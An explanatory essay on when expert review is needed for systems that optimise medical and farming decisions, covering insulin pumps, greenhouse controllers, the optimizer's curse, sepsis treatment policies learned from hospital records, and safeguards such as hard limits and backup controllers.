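# Expert review and full autonomy in systems that optimise medical and farming decisions

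## The optimisation loop and the places a person can occupy in it

An optimising system is a machine or program that searches possible actions for the one that scores best on a stated quantity, then carries it out or recommends it. Patients, hospitals and growers now use such systems to set insulin doses, draw up treatment plans, renew prescriptions, run greenhouses and water fields. Until recently, trained people made most of these decisions, and in many places they still check them.

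Whether a person needs to check the machine depends on what the checker does. A doctor who approves a dose before the patient gets it, a grower who glances at the climate chart twice a day and an engineer who reads last month's logs all oversee a machine, but each can prevent a different kind of harm. Telling these roles apart takes some knowledge of how the machine works.

### The parts of the loop

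The *objective* is the quantity that the system must maximise or minimise, such as profit per square metre or the share of the day that a patient's glucose stays in a safe range. *Measurements* give the present state of the patient or the crop. A *model* predicts the result of each possible action, and the *optimiser* picks the action whose predicted result scores best on the objective. New measurements then detect what the *action* changed, and this return path is the *feedback*. Engineers call the system a *closed loop* when measurements feed into the next action without a person passing them on.

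van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026), in *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning*, write the problem of growing tomatoes under glass in this form:

$$\max_{u(0),\dots,u(T-1)} \; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r\big(x(t),\,x(t+1),\,u(t)\big)$$

subject to

$$x(t+1)=f\big(x(t),u(t),d(t)\big),\qquad u_{\min}\le u(t)\le u_{\max},\qquad |u(t)-u(t-1)|\le 0.1\,u_{\max}$$

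Here *x* is the state of the greenhouse and its plants, *u* is everything the controller can change (heating, lamps, carbon dioxide, vents, screens) and *d* is the weather, which it cannot change. The function *f* is the model. The reward *r*, the objective for one time step, is fruit revenue minus running costs, with a penalty when the climate leaves its permitted range. The last two conditions are limits: no device may run beyond its capacity, and no setting may move by more than a tenth of its maximum in one step. The penalty is part of the reward, so a large enough gain in revenue can outweigh it, whereas a limit removes the action from the search.

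Solving this for a whole season at once takes too much computation. Many controllers therefore use *model predictive control*, in which they plan a short period ahead, carry out only the first step, then measure and plan again.

### An insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a glucose sensor worn on the body, a pump, and a control algorithm that connects them. The algorithm commonly adjusts the dose every five minutes, based on a forecast for the next 30 to 60 minutes. That allows up to 288 adjustments a day, far more than any clinician could approve one by one.

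*One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) describes the rules of one such algorithm. It uses the sensor reading and the record of recent insulin to forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead. If the forecast is below 112.5 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the pump reduces the steady background dose, and if it is below 70, the pump stops that dose. If the forecast is above 160, the pump raises the background dose. Above 180, the algorithm also calculates the extra dose needed to bring glucose down to 110, and the pump delivers 60% of it, at most once an hour. The next reading shows the effect, and the cycle starts again. If the sensor signal is missing for 20 minutes, automatic adjustment stops and the pump returns to the user's preset programme.

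*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* distinguishes three designs of insulin pump controller. Model predictive controllers forecast glucose and allow for insulin that is still active in the body. Proportional-integral-derivative controllers apply a formula to the distance from the target, the accumulated past error and the speed of change. Fuzzy-logic controllers follow rules modelled on the reasoning of experienced clinicians. A pump with a fixed formula does not search for its dose in the strict sense, because most of the searching took place earlier, when engineers tuned the formula. This difference matters little for review, since under all three designs the pump delivers insulin without anyone approving the individual adjustment.

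Meals are the exception. Galeano and colleagues note that nearly all current systems need the user to enter how much carbohydrate a meal contains. One system, the iLet, needs only a rough description.

### A greenhouse

An ordinary modern greenhouse already contains a closed loop. Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2019) explain in *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* that the grower chooses *setpoints*, target values for conditions such as temperature and humidity, and a process computer runs the heating, vents and lamps to hold them. Growers have trusted computers with this inner loop for decades. The newer step is to let computers run the outer loop as well, by choosing the setpoints.

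*Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in the Netherlands in which six algorithms controlled greenhouse conditions for a whole crop. The objective was net profit, calculated as the income from each pot minus its costs, relative to the floor area the pot took up. A pot earned nothing if less than a third of its fruit was red at harvest. Sensors measured temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, light and soil moisture, and a camera took a picture every hour. Each algorithm used these data to choose the temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide setpoints, the lamp and screen positions, and the interval between one-minute waterings. The climate computer read these choices every five minutes and adjusted the equipment to match.

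The greenhouse staff still had two jobs, moving the plants apart and harvesting them, which they did when the algorithm sent a message. The process could not run without them, but they had no say in it. A person's physical presence in the loop is therefore poor evidence that anyone is reviewing the decisions.

### Where a person can stand

The earliest position in the loop is *writing the objective*. Users of the CamAPS FX insulin system do this in a small way when they set their glucose target. The default is 105 mg/dL, but they can choose any value from 80 to 198 and vary it by time of day, in segments as short as half an hour, according to *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*. In the greenhouse competition, the organisers wrote the profit formula, and every algorithm had to use it.

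Someone can also *set limits*, like the hourly cap on the pump's correction doses. Local light-pollution rules required the greenhouse algorithms to keep the black-out screen closed from eight in the evening until midnight, regardless of profit. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) takes climate violations out of the profit calculation and limits their total with a separate constraint.

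Once the system is running, a person can *approve each action*, or *watch and step in*. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing. An approver is a "gate", because no decision takes effect without approval. A watcher is a "switch", who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. The two can look almost identical on a screen. One insulin pump might wait for the user to press "confirm", while another gives the user a minute to press "cancel". If the user is asleep, the first pump gives no insulin and the second gives the full dose.

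With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve or alter a decision before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under *full autonomy*, the system acts with no person approving or watching individual decisions, though people can still write the objective, set limits beforehand and *audit afterwards*. Baum and Laux count advance limits and later audits as varieties of on-the-loop control. The narrower meaning of "on the loop" is more useful for questions about review, because neither the auditor nor the person who set the limits looks at a particular dose before it is given.

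An audit can be technical or legal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from hospitals: a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient, a system designer tracks performance over many patients and retrains the model when it drifts, and a compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining. Only the radiologist can help the patient whose scan is being read. A pharmacist who reviews a day's renewals in one batch is still approving them despite the delay, because none is released before the review.

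Other sources use the vocabulary more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where a user has to prevent harm, to weapons, where a person authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where people's responses become training data. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects to the image of a loop because it comes from machines with sensors and motors, in which the result of each action returns to the controller, and many decision systems have no such return path. A glucose sensor registers the effect of a dose within hours, but a program that renews a prescription may never receive a record of how the patient fared, so someone has to find out.

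A single system can also combine several arrangements. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. An insulin pump also combines arrangements. The usual meal dose depends on what the user enters, while the pump adjusts the background dose by itself, with the user monitoring it during the day and nobody monitoring it at night. A user who enters a meal is mostly supplying a measurement that the sensor cannot make, rather than providing *expert review*, the check of a decision by someone qualified to make it.

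For this reason, the phrase "fully closed loop" is misleading in diabetes care. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, found it used for pumps that need no meal entries, for pumps that need no input of any kind, and for pumps with no human involvement even in oversight. A consensus framework of October 2026, which Isaacs (2026) discusses in *Diabetes Dialogue*, requires such systems to work without requiring patients to announce meals or exercise. Clinicians would still match patients to devices and teach them to recognise a failed infusion site.

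### What makes a decision high-stakes

A wrong decision can do severe harm. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death, and a spoiled crop can cost a grower the season's income. But severe harm is easier to accept if someone can notice it early and undo it, so early detection and reversibility matter as much as severity.

One factor is whether an action can be reversed. An insulin pump can stop adding insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered. Rapid-acting insulin under the skin has its strongest effect after roughly 90 minutes and can keep working for up to eight hours, according to *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*. The remedy for an overdose is sugar, and someone has to be awake to take it or give it.

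The other is delay. A greenhouse's climate responds within minutes, but a tomato fruit takes 40 to 60 days to develop, according to van Laatum and colleagues. A poor temperature strategy in the first week may therefore not show up in the harvest figures until it is too late to grow a replacement. The Dutch competition allowed a single crop cycle, so each algorithm had only one attempt.

These properties affect where a person can be useful. An audit cannot help a patient who has already had an irreversible dose, though it may protect the next one. Watching works badly when harm appears late, because the screen looks normal while the damage is happening. Approval comes early enough in both cases, but it works only if the approver can recognise a bad decision from what is visible at the time and there are few enough decisions to approve. A greenhouse system that chooses plant spacing once a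 day makes few enough decisions for a person to approve, but a pump that adjusts every five minutes makes too many, so protection has to come from limits.

### Two comparisons

Claims that review "improves results" can rest on either of two comparisons. One sets the system plus its reviewer against the expert working alone. The other sets the system plus its reviewer against the system working alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) puts them in symbols, with *X* for the correct answer, *H* for the human's answer, *A* for the system's and *F* for the final answer of the pair:

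- human augmentation: Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*H* = *X*)
- AI augmentation: Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*A* = *X*)

When both hold, the pair has achieved *synergy*. Human augmentation is a reason to give an expert the system, but only a comparison with the system alone can show whether the system needs the expert. In that comparison, the system must run as it would in practice, with its caps and fallbacks in place.

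In an invented example, an expert alone gets 80 of 100 decisions right, the system alone gets 90, and the two together get 86. A trial that compared the pair only with the expert would show a gain of six correct decisions, and readers might well credit the partnership. Yet removing the reviewer would add four more.

The mix-up is common because of how researchers design their studies. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, observed that many evaluations test only for human augmentation, while most people who talk about combining humans and AI assume synergy. The imbalance persists in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating survey of such experiments. Of its 1,955 measured effects comparing human-AI pairs with humans alone, only 171 come with a test of the AI by itself.

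Even the right comparison can mislead if it counts every error alike. In the invented case, the reviewer might have reached 86 by introducing six errors and correcting two. If the six were trivial changes of timing and the two were tenfold overdoses, the reviewer was well worth having despite lowering the accuracy. Gaube and colleagues accordingly judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a count of correct answers does not measure.

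## How an optimiser arrives at unsafe recommendations

Every predictive model makes errors, and many do no harm because nobody acts on them. But an optimiser takes the action with the highest predicted score, so overestimating a bad action's score makes the system more likely to choose it, while underestimating that score has no effect. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still produce harmful recommendations when an optimiser uses it to choose actions.

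### Objectives that stand in for something else

"Good health" and "a good harvest" are hard to write as formulas, so designers pick something they can measure instead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) traces the consequences in a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra nursing and clinic time. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the developers trained the program to predict each patient's medical costs over the following year, because sick people tend to cost more and insurance claims already contain the figures.

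The program predicted costs well. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers to care and distrust between patients and doctors as likely reasons. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Closing that gap in health would have raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

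Changing the program's objective partly solved this problem, whereas better cost predictions would not have. When the researchers trained new versions on the same records, the top-scoring group was 14.1% Black in the version that predicted costs and 26.7% Black in the version that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions.

Doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients whom the program flagged, but their decisions corrected very little of the shortfall in Black patients that the objective had caused. The enrolled patients were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been enrolled at random at each score level and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health at each level had been enrolled.

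Farming objectives have similar gaps. In the Dutch dwarf tomato competition, the rule that a third of a pot's fruit had to be red represented buyers' preference for ripe-looking plants. Few buyers would see much difference between a pot with 32% red fruit and one with 34%, but under the formula only the second can earn money. The plan with the highest predicted profit may therefore aim for just over a third, and a week of dull weather could then wipe out the income.

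The profit sum that van Laatum and colleagues use for greenhouse tomatoes has a different gap, which is that it leaves out anything after the last time step of the season. A similar sum for an irrigation system would not count salt left in the soil or the groundwater that next year's crop will need, unless someone added both to the reward. Some unusual greenhouse strategies have turned out well, though, so an odd-looking plan does not prove that the objective is bad.

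### The optimizer's curse

Even with the right objective, an optimiser tends to choose an action that turns out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value is overestimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose that option *i* has true value *μᵢ*, and that the system's estimate is *Vᵢ* = *μᵢ* + *εᵢ*, where the error *εᵢ* averages zero. Let *i*\* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option that is truly best. Then *V* is at least as high for *i*\* as for *b*, because the search picked *i*\*, and *μ* is at least as high for *b* as for *i*\*, because *b* is the best. Averaging over the errors gives

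$$E[V_{i^*}] \;\ge\; E[V_b] \;=\; \mu_b \;\ge\; E[\mu_{i^*}]$$

The left end is the result that the system forecasts, and the right end is the result that the user gets.

Suppose a system compares ten equally good treatments, using independent, normally distributed estimates with a standard deviation of 5 units. The highest of the ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the system overestimates its chosen treatment by about 7.7 units. The figure is 4.2 units with three treatments and 12.5 with a hundred, so a wider search makes the forecast less trustworthy. The overestimate shrinks as the treatments' true values differ more, and this pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulated figures in 2007.

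In this example the curse does not harm the patient, because all ten treatments are equally good. It becomes dangerous when the estimates for some treatments are much less precise than for others. Suppose nine treatments are common, each with a true value of 0 and a standard error of 1 unit. The tenth is rare, worse by 5 units, and has a standard error of 10. The rare treatment will still have the highest estimate about a quarter of the time, and in those cases its estimate will be about 12.5 units too high on average. *How Consistent are Clinicians* (2024) recounts the same worry about systems that learn to treat severe infections, because the usual treatments for very ill patients have poor results on record, while rare ones can have high but noisy estimates.

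The effect also appears in systems built on language models. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Policies*, ran two programs that automatically search for better instructions for a model that diagnoses rare diseases. The winning instructions put the right disease first in 62% and 68% of the 50 cases used to develop them, but in only 46% and 49% of 320 new cases. This was partly because the new cases were harder, since the model's score without any optimising also fell, from 42% to 33%. The rest of the drop is consistent with the instructions being too closely tailored to the 50 development cases, and both sets contained answers to particular cases from that group.

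Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian: start from a prior expectation of how good such options usually are, and pull each estimate towards it, pulling hardest on the noisiest. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *τ*, and the estimate has standard error *σ*, the adjusted value is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m)$$

With *m* = 0 and *τ* = 3, an estimate of 7.5 for the rare treatment shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 for a common one shrinks only to 1.35, so the common treatment ranks higher. The expected disappointment disappears if the prior is right. The idea has spread slowly. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, mentions a second paper that presented much the same analysis a year after Smith and Winkler's and received three citations in 20 years.

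### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids through a vein and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but the best doses remain uncertain. In 2018, researchers from Imperial College London and several American institutions published the AI Clinician, a system intended to learn better doses from hospital records. It used *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for finding the *policy* (a rule that assigns an action to every situation) that yields the most reward over time.

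The developers started with 17,083 stays in intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital. They summarised 48 facts about each patient every four hours and sorted the summaries into 750 groups of similar condition, which served as the *states*. The *actions* were 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. From the records, the developers counted how often each action in each state led to each other state, which gave a table of probabilities *T*. The *reward* was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not. The computer then looked for the policy that satisfies

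$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s*, and *γ*, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The values are noisy because the probabilities are estimates. Taking the "max" of up to 25 such values in each state introduces the optimizer's curse, and any overestimate passes back to earlier states. The developers limited this error by leaving out transitions they had seen fewer than five times.

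The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. In a second database, patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have recommended them 30% of the time.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

Trying an unproven policy on patients would be unethical, so the developers used *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how a new policy would have done from records of what doctors did. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight:

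$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient received at time *t*, and the bottom is the probability that the doctors would choose it. The policy's score is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. Patients whose treatment matched the new policy count heavily, and the rest count for little or nothing.

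Few patients' doses match the recommendations for long. If doctors give the recommended dose half the time, the chance of a match at all 13 decisions is about one in 8,000. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), a team that included three of the AI Clinician's developers, checked this on a similar sepsis policy in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight in the policy's score, and those patients had stayed for 3.7 four-hour periods, against 13 for patients in general.

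The same test gave absurd rankings. Under one version of the method, never treating anyone scored better than both the doctors and the learned policy. The only patients who match a no-treatment policy are those who received no treatment, and they were the least ill. Scoring the policy inside the model that produced it avoids the matching problem but was far too optimistic. The estimate was about 70 points, whereas saving every patient would have earned about 50 unless their stays also became much shorter.

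Gottesman and colleagues also found learned policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The calculation favoured minimal treatment because the records contained almost no evidence of how these patients fared with it.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, applied this criticism to the AI Clinician. They pointed out that in its developers' results, giving no drugs scored better than the doctors' treatment in most of 500 runs. They then rebuilt the system with data from 5,366 patients and described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version advised no treatment. They blamed the weighting and a reward that counted only survival,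 ignoring blood pressure during treatment.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the rebuilt system was a different model trained on a fraction of the data, and that nothing could be proved from one patient. They agreed that the no-drug score was an artefact of keeping only the healthiest patients, but argued that their own policy could not have benefited in this way because it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action.

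The reply convincingly answers the charge that the AI Clinician had simply learned to withhold treatment, but it does less to defend the score. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, the system recommended an action that at most one clinician in twenty had taken, and the estimates for such rarely taken actions are the most exposed to the optimizer's curse. The developers had also built 500 candidate policies and kept the one with the best statistical lower bound, which again meant choosing a maximum. They rightly tested that policy on a separate database of 79,073 stays, where it scored 84.5 against the doctors' 56.9. Testing on new patients removes the luck of that selection, but it cannot correct a scoring method that errs in the same direction in every hospital.

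As further evidence, the developers reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern for policies of random doses and of no treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to match what survivors received. Komorowski and colleagues themselves described the system as "nowhere near ready" to dose patients directly.

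### Sepsis systems since then

Several of the AI Clinician's developers later looked for specific dangers instead of relying on one overall score. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous decisions, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated or giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose pressure was already high. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors had made one of these choices 21,489 times, and the original AI Clinician would have made one 20,079 times. The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous choice and retrained the system, which reduced the number to 18,929.

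That is 12% fewer than the doctors, but almost 19,000 recommendations are still hazardous by the team's own definitions. A large enough expected benefit can still outweigh the deduction, as with the greenhouse penalty. Some of the choices may have been right, since the records omit things the doctors at the bedside knew.

The largest recent study concerns vasopressin, a second vasopressor that doctors add when the first, norepinephrine, is not enough. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. They trained the model on 3,608 of them, according to a summary from the European intensive care society ESICM, and tested it on the rest. The model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting the drug earlier, at a norepinephrine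 dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Lesnick reports in a digest for clinicians that patients whose treatment agreed with the model had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examined how far that figure can be trusted. The reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added one point for each reduction in norepinephrine, so many small reductions could outweigh a death. The stand-in problem can therefore arise even when the objective includes survival. The study also lacked data on important influences such as the choice of antibiotics. An unrecorded factor linked to both vasopressin and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 would be enough to explain the whole benefit. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have found a much smaller effect on deaths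 (risk ratio 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04), though they mostly tested whether to give the drug, not when.

OVISS is therefore a good reason to test earlier vasopressin, but it is weak evidence that a computer should decide when to start it. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, likewise told CHEST Physician that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. A randomised trial called VASSPR compares starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 with starting it at 0.4, according to its published protocol. The trial will test whether starting earlier helps, but it won't test a learned policy, because the hospitals follow fixed thresholds.

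Newer systems still rely mostly on past patient records. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for steroid doses on one American database and checked it on another. A review of May 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid management as retrospective and concludes that unsupervised use will need stronger evidence.

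### Protection that needs no reviewer

Engineers have several ways to keep an optimiser away from dangerous actions without asking a person to check each action. Each method's guarantee depends on an assumption that can fail.

**Hard limits** remove actions from the search whatever their score. *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by members of the OVISS team, restricts the system's choices to a range of feasible doses. If the equipment works, the system can never exceed such a limit, but a permitted dose can still be wrong for the patient. The limit itself must also be well chosen. Festor and colleagues note that some patients, including some with brain injuries, need high blood pressure, so a flat ban on the paper's "high pressure, high dose" hazard could block correct treatment.

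**Penalties for uncertainty** counter the optimiser's curse. The system ranks each action by its estimated value minus a multiple of the estimate's standard error. In the earlier example, with a multiple of one, the rare treatment falls from 7.5 to −2.5 and a common treatment falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so the system ranks the common one higher. Conservative Q-learning, which Zhang and colleagues used, has a similar aim and lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the records.

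If the lower bounds hold for all the actions at once, the chosen action is at least as good as its penalised score. But a standard error measures only random noise. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who were already dying, more records would shrink the standard error but leave the estimate of the drug's effect biased. Penalising uncertainty also makes the system slow to discover a better treatment that is rarely used.

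**Safe Bayesian optimisation** allows a system to try new settings a little at a time. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, starts with at least one setting that people already know to be safe. It fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the results so far, and this gives a lower bound *ℓ*(*x*) on the safety measure at each tested setting *x*. It may then try a new setting *x*′ only if

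$$\ell(x)-L\,\lvert x-x'\rvert \ge h$$

where *h* is the lowest acceptable value and *L* is the fastest rate at which the safety measure can change.

Suppose that soil moisture must stay above 10%, that 20 minutes of watering keeps it at 16% or more, and that each minute added or removed changes it by at most 2 percentage points. The system may try anything from 17 to 23 minutes. Each result can widen the safe range, and the system works outwards towards the best setting it can reach through safe steps. The designer chooses in advance the probability that the system never tries an unsafe setting.

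All of this depends on *L* and on the statistical model. If each minute really changed the moisture by 4 points, 17 minutes of watering could leave the soil at 4%. The method also assumes that the same setting has the same effect each time, apart from noise. This assumption is more plausible for a pump on a test bench than for a patient whose infection is getting worse.

**A backup controller** allows the optimiser to be as complicated as its designers like, provided that something simple can take over. The designers work out a set of states *C* from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. Before each step, a monitor checks the optimiser's proposed action *u* against the model from the greenhouse problem:

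$$f(x,u,d)\in C \quad\text{for every disturbance } d \text{ that the designers allow for}$$

If the check fails, the backup acts instead, so the system stays inside *C* whatever the optimiser recommends. This guarantee assumes that the model *f* is accurate enough, that no disturbance exceeds the allowance and that the monitor receives the true state.

The insulin pump uses a simple version of the idea when it loses the sensor signal and returns to its preset programme, though no proof supports it. A full version is harder because insulin acts with a delay and the pump cannot take it back. The safe set therefore has to include the insulin already under the skin as well as the current glucose reading, and the pump has to switch while that reading still looks normal. A full version is harder still for sepsis, where Festor and colleagues observe that experts do not agree on the safe limits and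 that no simulator is good enough to find them without putting patients at risk.

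## Local knowledge: what the system cannot see and how experts supply it

Limits, penalties and backup controllers can only use facts that have reached the system. A drip line may have blocked overnight, or a patient may have stopped taking a tablet because it caused dizziness, and a more careful search won't reveal either fact. *Local knowledge* means facts like these, which people on the spot know but the system's data omit. Supplying them is one of the main reasons for keeping an expert in the process. Whether this improves decisions depends on how much local knowledge the expert has and how often it is wrong.

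### The person on the spot

The best-known argument for local knowledge comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) criticised central economic planning on the grounds that even a board with the best scientists would lack knowledge of temporary local circumstances, such as a machine that stands idle this week or a worker whose skill nobody is using. Almost everyone has some knowledge of this kind, but it does little good unless they make the decision or help to make it.

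Hayek also did not think that statistics could convey such local knowledge to a central planner. Compiling them means grouping things that differ in place and quality, in ways that may matter a great deal for a particular decision. The AI Clinician's developers did this when they sorted sepsis patients into groups. Two patients in the same group would get the same recommendation, even if a nurse knew of an important difference that was missing from the records.

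But Hayek also thought that people on the spot need to know how things stand elsewhere, and in a market they learn much of this from prices. A nurse or a grower has no equivalent of a price, and has to rely on guidelines, colleagues or a machine trained on thousands of other cases. So his argument supports combining local knowledge with knowledge from elsewhere at least as much as it supports leaving the machine out.

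The political scientist James Scott similarly argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that planners who work from rules tend to leave out the know-how people gain through practice, because it is hard to turn into rules. He called this know-how *metis*, a Greek word, and gave the example of a pilot's feel for one particular harbour. He also described German scientific forestry, in which foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce because timber was all they counted. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and wildlife that kept the soil fertile.

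Both authors wrote before sensors were cheap. Soil probes and hourly photographs now record much of what only the grower used to know. The authors' arguments still apply to whatever a system's sensors and records miss, which may be a great deal on a hillside farm and very little in a research greenhouse.

### Broken legs

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl applied the argument to single decisions. He imagined a formula that uses a professor's age, subject and personality score to predict a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would ignore the formula. It has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have influenced the data behind it.

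Overruling the formula is right here because the fact is easy to check, its effect is almost certain and the formula does not already account for it. Some psychologists wanted to go further and treat every person as a special case. Meehl quoted one of them, Gordon Allport, who objected to the reasoning that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, then a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport argued that we could be certain about that one person if we knew all the causes. But nobody knows all the causes, so the practical question is whether the expert or the formula makes fewer mistakes with the knowledge available.

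The evidence on that question favours formulas. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface that Meehl added in 1996, which cites a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies from many fields. The clinician's informal judgement was more accurate than the statistical method in no more than 5% of the studies, and the two did about equally well in about half. Most of the studies compared a formula with a clinician working unaided, so they do not directly test a clinician who sees the formula's answer and changes it only now and then.

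The usual explanation for the clinicians' poor record is that experts see too many "broken legs", or apparent reasons to override the formula. A doctor may depart from the formula because a patient seems anxious or lives alone, even though that fact may have little effect on the outcome or the formula may already account for it through another measurement.

The problem is worse when broken legs are rare. Suppose a formula makes predictions for 1,000 evenings. On 10 of them a broken leg makes the prediction wrong, and on the other 990 the formula is right 90% of the time. An expert spots 8 of the 10 broken legs, but also imagines one on about 50 of the ordinary evenings. Spotting the real ones adds 8 correct predictions. Overriding the formula for the imagined ones turns about 45 right answers into wrong ones and 5 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of 40. To improve on the formula,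 the expert would have to raise fewer than 10 false alarms on the 990 ordinary evenings.

This calculation counts all mistakes equally, which is often inappropriate in medicine. If missing a broken leg did more than five times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the same expert would be worth having despite the false alarms.

### When the expert's information outweighs the noise

Doses and watering times are quantities, so an expert usually adjusts them by some amount instead of reversing a yes or no. Suppose that the best fertiliser rate for a field is *f* + *b*, where *f* is the formula's rate and *b* is a local difference that the formula has no data on. Across many fields, *b* averages zero and has variance *σ_b*². The grower estimates *b* with an independent error that also averages zero and has variance *σ_e*². If the grower adds a fraction *w* of that estimate to the formula's rate,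 the average squared error is

$$(1-w)^2\,\sigma_b^2 + w^2\,\sigma_e^2$$

With *w* = 0 the formula stands and the error is *σ_b*². With *w* = 1 the grower makes the full correction and the error is *σ_e*². A full correction therefore helps only if the grower's errors are typically smaller than the local differences themselves. A partial correction helps whenever

$$w < \frac{2\,\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

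and the best *w* is half of that limit. This is the same kind of shrinkage that Smith and Winkler recommended for an optimiser's own estimates.

If fields typically differ from the formula by 20 kilograms per hectare and the grower's estimates of the difference are typically off by 30, applying the grower's corrections in full raises the typical error from 20 to 30. But if the system applies only 31% of each correction, the typical error falls to about 17. So an expert whose corrections are too unreliable to apply in full can still improve the result.

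A real broken leg is different, because the expert is almost sure of the fact and its effect is large. If a patient is allergic to a drug, halving the dose would be absurd. A sensible system would therefore discount an expert's routine adjustments but apply in full those backed by a clear, checkable reason, so it must collect reasons as well as numbers.

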